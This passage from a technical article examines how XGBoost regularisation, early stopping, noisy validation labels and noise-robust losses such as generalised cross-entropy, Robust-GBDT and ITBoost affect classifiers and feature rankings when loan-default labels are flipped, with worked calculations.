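| The rows being explained | The trained model | Drift in the inputs, or altered inputs |
| Seeds and training samples | The source of the training data and the reference rows | Ordinary instability |
| The training period | The settings and the reference rows | Natural change, corrupted data or both |
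| Recorded labels to corrected labels | The training features, settings and reference rows | Wrong labels |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the labels, and it requires the bank to check loan outcomes. The bank could take a random sample of recent loans, correct their labels, and train one group of models on the recorded labels and another on the corrected ones. If the two groups' feature rankings differ by more than retraining alone would produce, wrong labels are affecting the ranking. This doesn't establish whether someone flipped the labels on purpose, because an accidental but systematic recording error would produce the same shift.

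## Regularisation and early stopping

The easiest response to labels that may be wrong is to change XGBoost's regularisation settings, which limit how closely a model fits its training data. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* recommends limiting complexity, for example with shallower trees, and adding randomness, for example by training each tree on a sample of the rows. Both make it harder for the model to fit individual flipped labels, but also to learn real patterns that are small or weak.

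### Number of rounds and learning rate

XGBoost tends to fit common patterns before individual exceptions, so the number of boosting rounds is the first setting to check. In the Dry Bean experiment described earlier, the model's predictions for flipped training examples moved from the true class towards the wrong label over 100 rounds. Eisenbürger and colleagues also found that with 30% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean test labels fell as training continued, and fell much faster under pair noise. The best stopping round may differ on other datasets and at learning rates other than their 0.3.

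Early stopping chooses the number of rounds automatically. The analyst sets aside validation rows, and XGBoost stops when the score on them has not improved for a chosen number of rounds, called the patience. This helps protect against random flips because the flips in the validation rows are unrelated to those in the training rows, so memorising a wrong training label does not improve the validation score.

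Eisenbürger and colleagues are inconsistent about how well early stopping works. They conclude that it preserved test accuracy, but also that it is not enough on its own to train a robust model. The second conclusion comes from a run on Covertype, a dataset of forest types, with 30% pair noise, where removing or relabelling suspect examples sharply lowered test log-loss but also lowered accuracy.

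The two findings are compatible. If an example's class is certain but 30% of such examples carry the wrong label, a model that matches the recorded proportions gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. Its log-loss on the correct labels is 0.36, even if it picks the right class every time. Stopping at a different round can lower this loss only by making the model more confident than the recorded labels justify.

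A model with a lower learning rate needs more rounds to learn any pattern, real or false. It needs about three times as many at 0.1 as at 0.3. Training therefore takes longer, but early stopping can choose from a finer series of models, which is the main benefit. If the analyst trains until the training loss stops falling, the model will still fit the flipped labels, even with a lower learning rate.

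More rounds are sometimes better. The AdaBoost models of Wyner and colleagues kept improving for 1,000 rounds even though 20% of the labels were wrong. On clean data, stopping too soon also leaves out weak features, such as feature B in the five-tree example, which first appears in the fifth tree.

### Depth, minimum child weight, λ and γ

A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, so 1,000 examples average at least 125 per leaf, compared with about 16 at the default depth of 6. In larger leaves, the correct labels are more likely to outnumber the flipped ones. But each path through the tree can test only three features, so a model made of such trees can only approximate a pattern that depends on four features at once.

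The next settings act on individual leaves. Suppose a borrower defaulted, the bank recorded the loan as repaid, and the model currently gives it a 0.95 probability of default. With p = 0.95 and y = 0, the gradient is 0.95 and the Hessian is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If a leaf contains only this loan and λ is 0, its value is

w = −0.95/0.0475 = −20.

At a learning rate of 0.3, this single leaf would cut the predicted probability of default from 0.95 to about 0.05. With the default λ of 1, the value is

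w = −0.95/(0.0475 + 1) ≈ −0.91,

and the prediction falls only to 0.935. Fifteen trees in a row would have to isolate the loan before its prediction dropped below 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would take about 45.

The default `min_child_weight` of 1 rules out this leaf, because 0.0475 is too small. A leaf needs at least 22 examples with this prediction to reach the minimum. If the other 21 are correctly labelled defaults, the gradients sum to −0.10 and the leaf value is about +0.05 with λ = 1, so the flipped label does almost no harm.

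Raising γ, the minimum gain for a split, prevents splits that only isolate a few flipped labels. Suppose `min_child_weight` is 0 and a node contains 100 loans, each with a predicted default probability of 0.95, of which 95 are recorded as defaults and five as repayments. Isolating one of the recorded repayments has a gain of 9.6 with λ = 0, but only 0.5 with λ = 1. With λ = 1, a γ of 2 would block this split, even if XGBoost compares γ with a gain twice as large as the formula's, as its printed scores suggest.

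This protection removes more useful splits on small tables. Suppose a feature divides n balanced examples into equal halves whose shares of positives differ from 50% by d. With λ = 0, the split's first-round gain is 2nd². If n is 1,000 and γ is 5 on the formula's scale, the split is kept only if d exceeds 5 percentage points on clean labels. With 20% symmetric noise, the true difference must exceed 8.3 points. With 100,000 examples, these minimums fall to 0.5 and 0.8 points. A large table can therefore use a higher γ without losing many useful splits, because the gains from splits that look good by chance hardly grow with table size.

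### Sampling and the cap on leaf values

Setting `subsample` to 0.5, instead of the default of 1, leaves each flipped label out of about half the trees. `min_child_weight` then counts only the sampled rows, so the minimum of 22 examples corresponds to about 44 rows in the full table. This also makes real groups of that size harder to learn.

XGBoost also offers gradient-based sampling, which samples each row with probability proportional to √(g² + λh²). This is a poor choice when labels may be wrong. With λ = 1, the flipped loan at p = 0.95 is about 14 times as likely to be sampled as a correctly labelled default with the same prediction. Flipped labels would therefore appear in far more trees than under uniform sampling, XGBoost's standard setting.

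Column sampling limits the features available to each tree, level or split. It can keep an irrelevant feature from isolating the same flipped examples in every tree, but it can also remove useful features. The three column settings multiply, so with 64 features and all three set to 0.5, only 8 features are available at each split. If only one of the 64 is informative, it is unavailable at seven out of eight splits on average.

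The last setting, `max_delta_step`, caps the size of leaf values and is off by default. According to the XGBoost documentation, it usually isn't needed but may help when one class is very rare. In the single-leaf example, a cap of 1 would change the leaf value from −20 to −1, but at the default λ the value is already −0.91, so the cap has no effect. The cap matters more for leaves that contain several flipped labels.

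These limits can also reduce what the model learns from correct labels. Suppose 30 other loans also have a predicted default probability of 0.95, but the borrowers all repaid because they had guarantors. A tree can isolate these loans by splitting on a guarantor feature. The table compares the leaf values.

| Settings | One flipped label | 30 correctly labelled repayments |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, no minimum child weight | −20 | −20 |
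| λ = 1, no minimum child weight | −0.91 | −11.8 |
| λ = 10, no minimum child weight | −0.09 | −2.5 |
| λ = 1, no minimum child weight, cap of 1 | −0.91 | −1 |
| λ = 1, minimum child weight of 1 (default) | Leaf forbidden | −11.8 |
| λ = 1, minimum child weight of 2 | Leaf forbidden | Leaf forbidden |

The defaults block the single flipped label and let the model learn the real group quickly. Stronger settings add little protection against isolated flips and slow the learning of the real group. Eisenbürger and colleagues likewise report that XGBoost's default settings worked best in their experiments, although they give no figures for the alternatives. The right-hand column would be the same if the 30 borrowers had all defaulted and someone had flipped their labels.

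### When the validation labels are wrong too

Early stopping and tuning depend on validation labels, which usually come from the same records as the training labels. Symmetric noise shrinks the expected gaps in accuracy between models but preserves the models' ranking. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) prove that symmetric noise is the only kind for which the most accurate model on noisy labels is also the most accurate on clean ones, whatever the data and the models. The proof assumes unlimited validation rows and a flip rate low enough that the true class remains the most common label.

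The guarantee covers accuracy, but XGBoost's default metric for classification is log-loss. Suppose 90% of the borrowers in a group truly default on their loans, and 20% symmetric noise lowers the recorded share to 74%. One model predicts 0.90 for the group and another predicts 0.74.

| Prediction | Log-loss on clean labels | Log-loss on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

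The wrong probability scores better on the noisy labels, but both models predict default, so their accuracy is the same. An analyst who needs only the correct class can stop on the error rate instead. The error rate is coarse and may not change for many rounds, so it needs a large validation set.

Class-dependent noise can also reverse the ranking of models by accuracy. Suppose half of all borrowers default, and the bank wrongly records one in five defaults as a repayment. Model X catches 90% of defaults and correctly passes 80% of good loans, while model Y catches 70% and passes 95%. X's true accuracy is 85% and Y's is 82.5%, but on the recorded labels X scores 77% and Y scores 78.5%. Based on these scores, the bank would choose Y, which misses three times as many defaults as X.

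In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that under class-dependent noise, the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones if two conditions hold. Each class must keep its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one, and a perfect classifier must be among the candidates. The second condition fails for loan defaults, because some borrowers default through bad luck that the features don't capture.

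Toner and Storkey's experiments suggest that noisy validation labels may be a greater risk for trees than for neural networks. They trained single decision trees of increasing depth on data with 42% pair noise and chose the depth with the best accuracy on noisy validation labels. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18% below that of the best depth. A neural network trained on the same data reached its best noisy and clean accuracy at almost the same point in training. These results come from only one dataset with an extreme flip rate, and the trees were not boosted.

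Their larger tests covered neural networks on ten noisy image datasets with six losses. Early stopping on noisy labels did as well as stopping on clean ones, or nearly so, in 93% of the settings. It did better than training for the full number of rounds in only 75% of them, so early stopping sometimes made the model worse. Once the noise made a wrong class more common than the true one, stopping on noisy labels quickly became unreliable.

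Feature-dependent errors are the most difficult case. *crowd-hpo* (2025), a study of tuning on labels from many annotators, cites a 2017 experiment by Inouye and colleagues in which ordinary validation was misleading when systematic errors were confined to part of the data. Their remedy was to estimate the noise pattern, add more of the same noise to the training labels, and leave the validation labels unchanged. Models that fitted the false pattern too closely then scored worse. This improved on standard cross-validation, but it requires a good estimate of the pattern. In an image example from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), with 40% feature-dependent noise, one classifier scored 45.9% on the noisy validation labels, below a rival, although its accuracy on clean labels was 69.9%.

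### How many clean validation labels are enough

Suppose two models differ by 2 points in true accuracy and disagree on 6% of loans. To choose the better one 95% of the time, the bank needs about 400 clean validation labels. With 20% symmetric noise, it needs about 1,100, or 2.8 times as many. A large noisy validation set can therefore replace a small clean one when the flips are random.

Chen and colleagues give a more general bound. For a single model fixed in advance and tested on 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% chance that its measured accuracy is no more than 4.8 points above its accuracy on the noisy distribution. If the analyst picks the best of 100 candidates, the margin rises to 6.8 points by the same argument, which is equivalent to 11 points of true accuracy at 20% symmetric noise. This larger margin is conservative because models tested on the same rows share much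 of their sampling error.

When flips are systematic, even a few clean validation labels are more useful than any number of corrupted ones. In the earlier example of 20% targeted flips, the model that follows feature B would score higher than the more accurate one that follows A if the validation labels had the same errors, however many rows there were. With 100 clean labels, the bank would almost always rank the two models correctly.

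These labels must be separate from the 4,000 checked loans in the clean holdout. The bank could check a few hundred more loans, chosen at random, plus extra ones from any supplier it distrusts. According to XGBoost's *Python Package Introduction*, early stopping uses the last evaluation set if the analyst supplies several, so the clean validation set should come last in the list.

The direct evidence that clean validation labels help comes from models other than boosted trees. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most methods did better when they used clean labels for tuning and early stopping. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), which also doesn't cover boosted trees, presents Label Wave, a method that chooses the stopping point without a validation set. In tests with 20% to 60% noise, Label Wave selected more accurate models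 than a holdout set did, and larger holdout sets led to better choices than smaller ones.

Published results can also make early stopping look easier than it is. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) observes that most studies report either the best test accuracy from any round or the average over the last few rounds. Someone who has only noisy validation labels can't choose the best round by its test accuracy. The benchmark therefore also reports test accuracy at the round with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels, which is closer to what a practitioner would get.

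*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the number of trees in XGBoost, with 250 tuning trials for each. Setting a high limit and relying on early stopping did about as well as tuning the number directly, and the results differed by less than one point on most datasets. The researchers did not add label noise. A search up to October 2026 found no experiment that tuned XGBoost's individual settings across a range of flip rates, so the advice here about depth, λ, γ and sampling rests mainly on calculation.

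### Patterns that no setting removes

Stronger regularisation removes weaker patterns first, and after the 20% targeted flips the true pattern, A, is the weaker one. A has a first-round gain of 80, while B has a gain of 320. Stopping after one round leaves a model that uses only B. Raising γ to 100 removes A from the first tree and keeps B. Larger values of λ shrink both features' leaf values by the same proportion. Deeper trees don't help either, because only 35 of the 170 examples with A high and B low have positive labels, although 135 are truly positive. Each of these models would be about 70% accurate on clean labels.

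The settings can still help if the attacker flips too few labels to form a leaf. Five flipped loans with predictions of 0.95 have a total Hessian of 0.24, so the default minimum child weight prevents them from forming their own leaf. The collection agency in the earlier threat model could flip 3% of 16,000 training labels, or 480. At the same prediction of 0.95, those loans would have a total Hessian of 22.8. A minimum child weight high enough to keep them from forming a leaf would do the same to any real group of the same size and prediction.

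In discussing their own robust boosting method, Su and colleagues say that systematic or adversarial label errors leave stable patterns resembling those of correctly labelled but difficult examples. They say no method can tell the two apart without clean validation data or other information from outside the training set. A clean validation set can reveal that every candidate model performs badly, but choosing among those models can't restore the correct labels.

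A theorem about boosting, discussed in the next section, shows that early stopping and L1 limits can fail even under symmetric noise, where labels are flipped at random.

### Why importance rankings need equal settings

Regularisation changes feature importance even when the labels are correct. In the clean worked example, B has no importance after four rounds and 5% of the total gain after five. If each tree can use only one of the two features, chosen at random, B's expected share of the splits rises from 20% to 50%. A high γ can remove a weak feature from the ranking. If an analyst tightens the settings after finding wrong labels and then compares the new ranking with the old one, they can't tell which changes came from the labels and which from the settings.

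Isolating the effect of the flips requires training both groups of models with the same settings and for the same number of rounds. Early stopping can give them different numbers of rounds. If the clean models stop at round 80 and those trained on flipped labels stop at round 40, features that enter late will seem to have lost importance because of the flips. The analyst can fix the number of rounds, or train the clean models to both 40 and 80 rounds to measure how much of the shift comes from stopping earlier. If the bank plans to retune after finding bad labels, it can report the comparison with retuned models separately.

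After early stopping, XGBoost's native `train` function returns the model from the last round, not the best one. The scikit-learn and R interfaces automatically predict with the trees up to the best round, but the native Python interface uses all the trees. With a patience of 50, importance scores from a native model can include 50 trees added after the validation score stopped improving. Those trees are the most likely to have fitted flipped labels, so the analyst should cut the model back to its best round before computing importances.

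## Noise-robust losses and down-weighted gradients

Under log-loss, an example's gradient is largest when its label contradicts a confident prediction, as flipped labels typically do. Detection methods use these large gradients to find suspect labels, while noise-robust losses shrink the gradients and leave the labels unchanged. Much of the interest in such losses comes from a theorem about a different kind of model from XGBoost's, which seems to show that ordinary losses are the reason boosting handles flipped labels poorly.

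### Four points that defeat a linear booster

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting algorithms that minimise a convex loss. The loss is a function of the margin z, which is the label y (+1 or −1) times the score, so z is positive when the prediction is right. The loss must be smooth and convex, never rise as the margin grows, slope downwards at z = 0 and approach zero for large margins. AdaBoost's loss, e^(−z), and XGBoost's log-loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)) in this notation, both meet these conditions.

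The model in the theorem is a weighted sum of two features, α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The training set has four examples, all positive:

- one at (1, 0)
- two at (γ, −γ)
- one at (γ, 5γ)

Here γ is a small positive number, not XGBoost's split penalty. On clean labels, any positive weight on x₁ alone classifies all four examples correctly. Long and Servedio proved that for every such loss and every symmetric flip rate between 0 and 50%, some value of γ makes the booster misclassify both copies of (γ, −γ), so its error on the true labels is 50%.

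With log-loss, 10% symmetric noise and γ = 0.02, the best weights work out at about 2.5 for x₁ and 9.3 for x₂:

| Example | Share recorded as positive | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 90% | 0.92 |
| (0.02, −0.02), two copies | 90% | 0.47 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 90% | 0.73 |

To predict 0.9 for the two copies using x₁ alone, the model would need a weight of about 110. The example at (1, 0) would then have a score of 110, and every flipped copy of it would add a loss of 110. Combining a small weight on x₁ with a larger one on x₂ gives a much lower loss. The example at (0.02, 0.10) lies five times as far along x₂ as the two copies do in the other direction, so it determines the sign of that weight, and the model misclassifies the two copies.

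Stopping early doesn't help at any number of rounds. An L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute weights, doesn't help either, although the proof for that case needs different data and gives an error just under 50%.

### Trees can fit the same four points

The failure depends on the restriction to weighted sums. Long and Servedio explain that a linear model has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses, whereas an unrestricted model could give every example the same low confidence. In the case above, it would predict 0.9 for every example.

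Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) developed this point into a reply in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. They first showed that the linear model also fails under a wider family of losses, including some that treat the two classes differently. They then designed ModaBoost, which uses the same boosting procedure to build several kinds of model. It can fail just as badly on the four points with a linear model, but with decision trees it learns the best possible predictor at any flip rate below 50%. Small experiments on the same data supported this. Because the loss and the procedure were the same in both cases, they attribute the failure to the linear model.

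They did not test XGBoost, but the result is easy to check by hand. Two splits on x₂ put the three locations in separate leaves, each with 90% positive labels, and with enough rounds all the predictions approach 0.9. An XGBoost model is still vulnerable if every tree has a single split and every feature is binary, because the trees then add up to a linear model.

Ghosh and colleagues proved a stronger result for single trees. As the number of examples at every node grows, a tree trained under symmetric noise becomes identical to one trained on clean labels. The proof has several conditions:

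- The flip rate is below 50%.
- The tree scores splits by Gini impurity, by misclassification rate or by the twoing rule, which favours splits whose two sides have very different class shares.
- Each node has a single best split.
- The tree stops at a fixed depth or node size, or when no split has a positive gain.

The result extends to random forests because it applies to each tree.

Their experiments show how much the large-sample condition matters. On 40,000 artificial examples with 40% of the labels flipped, trees with at least 250 examples per leaf were 99.7% accurate. A linear support vector machine was 80.0% accurate, the same as always predicting the larger class. On Splice, a real dataset of 3,175 examples, the tree's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 73.6%, even with at least 50 examples per leaf.

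For XGBoost, the proof covers only the first tree. Still, neither theorem gives a reason to abandon log-loss in boosted trees. The better reason is that later trees fit individual flipped labels when data is limited, as in the earlier calculations.

### Losses that cancel symmetric noise

A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the score s:

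ℓ(s, +1) + ℓ(s, −1) = C

At flip rate η, the expected loss for an example whose true label is y is then

(1 − η)ℓ(s, y) + ηℓ(s, −y) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(s, y) + ηC.

If a loss's values for the two possible labels add up to the same constant at every prediction, and both classes have the same flip rate below 50%, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant. The same model therefore minimises both the clean and the noisy versions. Mean absolute error meets this condition on the loss because it equals 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label, so its two values always add up to 1. Log-loss does not meet it, since its two values add up to 1.39 at a prediction of 0.5 and to 3.05 at 0.95.

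The guarantee is only that noise won't make the best model worse, and that model can still be inaccurate on clean data. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is symmetric and convex, but *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) describes a simple clean dataset on which a linear model that minimises it has an error of 50%. The loss also has a constant slope, so a booster can keep choosing the same weak learner.

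In XGBoost, the unhinged loss gives every example a gradient of +1 or −1 and a Hessian of 0 in every round, so without row or column sampling, every round would produce the same tree. This may partly explain why the noise-robust versions of XGBoost did poorly in the benchmark by Le Baher and colleagues. Those versions used the unhinged loss and the ramp loss, a capped version of it, and `min_child_weight` had to be 0 because both losses have zero Hessians. These losses outperformed the asymmetric ones only when more than about 26% of the labels were wrong on the Spambase dataset and 29% on Phishing. The asymmetric losses were hinge and squared error, so the benchmark doesn't show how symmetric losses compare with XGBoost's usual log-loss.

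### Generalised cross-entropy in XGBoost

Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between log-loss and mean absolute error:

ℓ = (1 − p^q)/q

Again p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. As q approaches 0 the formula becomes log-loss, and at q = 1 it is mean absolute error. Differentiating with respect to the score of the recorded label gives

size of gradient = p^q (1 − p)

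Hessian = p^q (1 − p)[(1 + q)p − q].

The gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the model's predicted probability for the example's given label, so an example counts for less when that probability is low. The table uses q = 0.7, which researchers recommend for neural networks.

| Probability of recorded label | Gradient size, log-loss | Gradient size, GCE | Hessian, log-loss | Hessian, GCE |
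|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.250 | 0.046 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.160 | −0.093 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.048 | −0.072 |

The Hessian turns negative once p falls below q/(1 + q), or 0.41 here. XGBoost's leaf value, −G/(H + λ), is the lowest point of a parabola only if H + λ is positive. If H + λ is negative, the parabola opens downwards and the formula gives its highest point.

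The loan from the previous section that defaulted but was recorded as repaid has a predicted default probability of 0.95. If it were alone in a leaf with λ = 0, the leaf's value would be +1.6, which would raise the predicted default probability instead of lowering it. Leaf values can also become very large in magnitude when H + λ is close to zero. With λ = 1 and no minimum child weight, a leaf with 13 such loans would have a value of −23, and a leaf with 14 would have a value of +353.

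Luo, Quan and Xu (2023), in *Robust-GBDT*, keep the negative Hessians and rely on the minimum child weight to reject any leaf whose total Hessian is too low. They argue that the Hessian needs to be positive only where p is at least 0.5, a condition that generalised cross-entropy satisfies and mean absolute error narrowly fails. For losses that fail it, they suggest adding a small constant to p whenever p is 0.5 or less. Another option is to replace the Hessian with one that is always positive, such as the log-loss Hessian or a constant 1.

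The choice decides how well the model can learn genuine exceptions. The previous section had 30 loans with a predicted default probability of 0.95 that were all repaid because they had guarantors. With λ and `min_child_weight` at their default of 1, a leaf containing only these loans would have the following values:

| Loss | Hessian used | Total Hessian | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | Its own | 1.4 | −11.8 |
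| GCE | Its own | −2.2 | Leaf forbidden |
| GCE | Log-loss Hessian | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| GCE | 1 for every example | 30 | −0.1 |

Generalised cross-entropy with its own Hessian would rule out this leaf even if it held 30,000 such loans. The model therefore has to learn the guarantor rule in the early rounds, before it becomes confident that these borrowers will default. The same mechanism protects against flipped labels. In the earlier example with the irrelevant feature C, log-loss allowed a split that isolated six examples, five of them recorded as negative in a region where the model predicted 0.74. Under generalised cross-entropy, those six have a total Hessian of −0.25, so XGBoost would reject the split.

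Rare classes can cause problems from the first round. If 5% of borrowers default and the model starts at that rate, every recorded default starts with p = 0.05, as if its label were suspect. Any leaf in which more than 38% of the loans are recorded defaults then has a negative total Hessian, so the model can't isolate its riskiest borrowers. Starting every prediction at 0.5 avoids this. Luo and colleagues start there, but say the starting value hardly affects the final results.

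Generalised cross-entropy also distorts probabilities. If a share r of a group has positive labels, the best score under this loss is the log-odds of r, divided by 1 − q. At q = 0.7, every score is 3.3 times the log-odds. For the earlier group with a true default rate of 90% and a recorded rate of 74%, a fully trained model predicts 0.97. The predicted class is still right, but a bank that sets interest rates from the predictions would have to recalibrate them on clean labels.

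### Which losses change a tree's splits

An ordinary decision tree chooses splits by how much they reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are. In *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, Wilton and Ye derive the impurity that corresponds to each loss:

| Loss | Impurity |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Gini |
| Log-loss | Entropy |
| GCE with q between 0 and 1 | Between entropy and misclassification |
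| Mean absolute error, zero-one loss, GCE with q of at least 1 | Misclassification, the share of labels outside the largest class |

The losses in the last row all lead to the same splits. Wilton and Ye call them conservative because a node stops splitting once no available split would change the majority class on either side. This keeps a tree from fitting scattered flips, but it can also prevent useful splits. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers default, and a split would separate a group with a 2% default rate from one with 20%. Most borrowers in both groups repay, so misclassification impurity doesn't fall and the tree doesn't make the split. Wilton and Ye saw this underfitting in their tests when there was little noise. Generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 doesn't stop trees in this way, but varying q didn't seem to make their trees more robust.

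Their own proposal, the negative exponential loss, is

ℓ = min{1, e^(−z−μ)}, with μ ≥ 0.

Because the loss is capped at 1, a badly contradicted label adds no more loss however confident the prediction becomes. If m is the share of the smaller class in a node, the impurity is the lesser of m and λ√(m(1 − m)), where λ = 2e^(−μ) is a robustness setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to XGBoost's penalty. At λ = 1, the impurity is the misclassification rate, m. At λ = 0.5, it is the misclassification rate only in nodes where m is below 20%. More mixed nodes use the second expression, which can fall even when a split leaves the majority class unchanged. The tree can therefore keep splitting where labels are mixed and stop where one class clearly dominates.

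Wilton and Ye compared this loss with seven other losses and splitting rules on six datasets of images, text and tables. They applied symmetric noise of up to 40% and class-dependent noise, trained on five noisy versions of each dataset, and measured accuracy on clean test labels. For single trees, the new loss was almost always among the best. In forests of 100 trees, the differences between losses were much smaller. Their trees had no depth limit and could have one example per leaf, which makes memorising flipped labels as easy as possible. They did not test boosting. The benefit would probably be smaller in XGBoost, because its default limits already prevent some of this memorisation.

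XGBoost doesn't use these impurities. When every prediction starts at 0.5, all the first-round gradients have the same size and all the Hessians are equal. In the worked example with features A and B and λ = 0, switching from log-loss to generalised cross-entropy changes the first-round gains from 320 and 80 to 657 and 164, so A's gain is still four times B's. The new loss can change the first tree's splits only through thresholds such as γ and `min_child_weight`. It begins to matter in the second round, when some predictions are more confident than others.

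### Robust-GBDT

Luo and colleagues put a robust loss into XGBoost and LightGBM, and published their code. Because many of their datasets have one rare class, they multiply generalised cross-entropy by an extra factor:

ℓ = (1 − p)^r (1 − p^q)/q

The factor (1 − p)^r lowers the loss on examples that the model already predicts well, which gives the other examples relatively more weight. This partly counteracts p^q, which reduces the influence of badly predicted examples. The analyst has to tune r and q to balance the two effects.

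They tested the method on 15 two-class and 10 multi-class datasets with stated noise levels from 0% to 40%. The baselines were standard XGBoost and LightGBM, AdaBoost, LogitBoost, bagging and a random forest. They ranked all eight methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best, and repeated the test five times. Two-class results use the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds the rare class without raising false alarms. Multi-class results use accuracy.

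| Average rank | XGBoost | Robust XGBoost | LightGBM | Robust LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class datasets | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.74 | 2.02 |
| Multi-class datasets | 3.96 | 2.48 | 4.92 | 2.34 |

The multi-class averages here are recalculated from the individual ranks. The published averages are lower, apparently because the researchers divided the totals by 15 instead of 10.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and Luo and colleagues say that the four boosting methods perform similarly on some datasets. The robust versions also scored higher on the two-class datasets with no added noise, so part of their advantage may come from better handling of rare classes, or from having two more settings to tune, rather than from resistance to flipped labels. An ablation on six datasets supports the rare-class explanation, because removing the rare-class factor did little harm on fairly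 balanced data but much more on unbalanced data. Setting q to 0, which removes the robust part, also clearly reduced performance.

In the two-class tests, the stated noise level is the share of the rare class whose labels the researchers flipped. They then flipped the same number of labels in the common class. On a dataset of abalone measurements with 130 negatives for each positive, a 40% noise level therefore makes only 0.6% of all labels wrong, but 40% of the recorded positives are false. The multi-class tests used pair noise.

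All of these results come from the method's developers. Su and colleagues cited Robust-GBDT but left it and other specialised robust boosting methods out of their comparison, saying that such methods lacked maintained open-source implementations.

### ITBoost

ITBoost, which Su and colleagues presented in May 2026, tries to separate flipped labels from correctly labelled but difficult examples. Both have large gradients, so the method looks at how each example's error changes during training:

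1. In each round, record a 1 if the example's residual (the negative of its gradient) is positive and a 0 otherwise.
2. Measure the complexity of the resulting string with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which gives low values to repetitive strings and high values to irregular ones.
3. Rescale the complexities so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the result C̄.
4. Fit the next tree with each example weighted by |g| × e^(−C̄).

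The second factor, the trust score, ranges from 1 for the most regular history to 0.37 for the most irregular. Su and colleagues expect flipped labels to produce irregular histories.

With two classes and log-loss, this can't work as described. The residual is y − p, where y is 1 or 0, so it is always positive for examples labelled positive and always negative for those labelled negative. Every string is therefore all ones or all zeros, whether the label is right or wrong. The residual's sign could change under squared error, where a score can overshoot the label. The published algorithm accepts any loss, but the theoretical analysis assumes log-loss.

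The weights also protect less than they appear to, because they include |g|. When the tree fits the residuals, a flipped label with |g| = 0.95 and the lowest possible trust score still has seven times the weight of a correct label with |g| = 0.05 and full trust. Ordinary gradient boosting would weight the two equally at this step.

Su and colleagues tested ITBoost on five two-class datasets against six boosting methods and TabPFN, the pretrained model described earlier. With the original labels, it was the most accurate on all five:

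| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN | ITBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVA_Uterus | 90.3% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Madelon | 81.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Jasmine | 79.6% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Bioresponse | 79.8% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Creditcard | 96.4% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

The ITBoost paper added label noise only to the Jasmine dataset, where it reports that ITBoost stayed ahead under both symmetric and class-dependent noise. In a case study with 20% noise, the average weight of flipped examples started high and then fell steadily. The paper presents this as proof that the trust score works, but the weights would also fall if the model were memorising the wrong labels, since the gradient magnitude |g| shrinks as the model fits a label.

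ITBoost's gains on the original labels are surprisingly large. It beat its closest rival by 8.6 points on Jasmine and 11.1 on Bioresponse. Resistance to mistakes in the original labels can't easily explain this, because the test folds would contain the same mistakes. All of the results are the developers' own, so an independent replication would be valuable. It should include 50% symmetric noise, where two-class labels carry no information. If any method scored well at that noise level, test information would probably have leaked into training.

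ITBoost is also slow. It took 14 seconds to train on Jasmine, compared with 0.15 seconds for XGBoost, and the extra time grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Choosing the settings without clean labels

Every robust loss has a setting that controls how much to discount labels that contradict the model's predictions, and the right value depends on the unknown flip rate. Luo and colleagues tuned theirs on the noisy training data, and Wilton and Ye chose λ using a noisy fifth of the training set. Tuning on noisy labels is reasonable under symmetric noise if the analyst compares accuracy and has enough validation rows.

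Choosing q by comparing log-loss on the noisy labels would push q towards 0, which turns generalised cross-entropy back into ordinary log-loss. For the group with 74% positive labels, log-loss on the noisy labels is 0.57 for a prediction of 0.74, but 0.93 for the prediction of 0.97 that generalised cross-entropy produces at q = 0.7.

### Class-dependent and chosen flips

The guarantee for symmetric losses extends to class-dependent noise only under extra conditions, including that some classifier achieves zero loss on clean labels. Loan defaults don't meet this condition. When the bank lost one in five default reports, a group with a true default rate of 60% had a recorded rate of 48%. A model trained with log-loss predicts 0.48 for this group and one trained with generalised cross-entropy predicts 0.43, so both predict repayment.

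If the bank knows the error rates a and b from the transition matrix, it can fix this without a robust loss. A true default rate of 50% corresponds to a recorded rate of a + (1 − a − b)/2, which is 40% here. A log-loss model with its threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.4 would classify the group correctly. But estimating a and b usually requires some checked labels.

Targeted flips can make a robust loss perform worse than ordinary log-loss. In the group with A high and B low, whose true labels are mostly positive, the 20% targeted flips left only 35 positive labels among 170. A fully trained log-loss model predicts 0.21 for this group, while one trained with generalised cross-entropy predicts 0.01. The 35 positive labels are correct, but generalised cross-entropy shrinks their gradients because they contradict the majority.

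### Effects on feature importance

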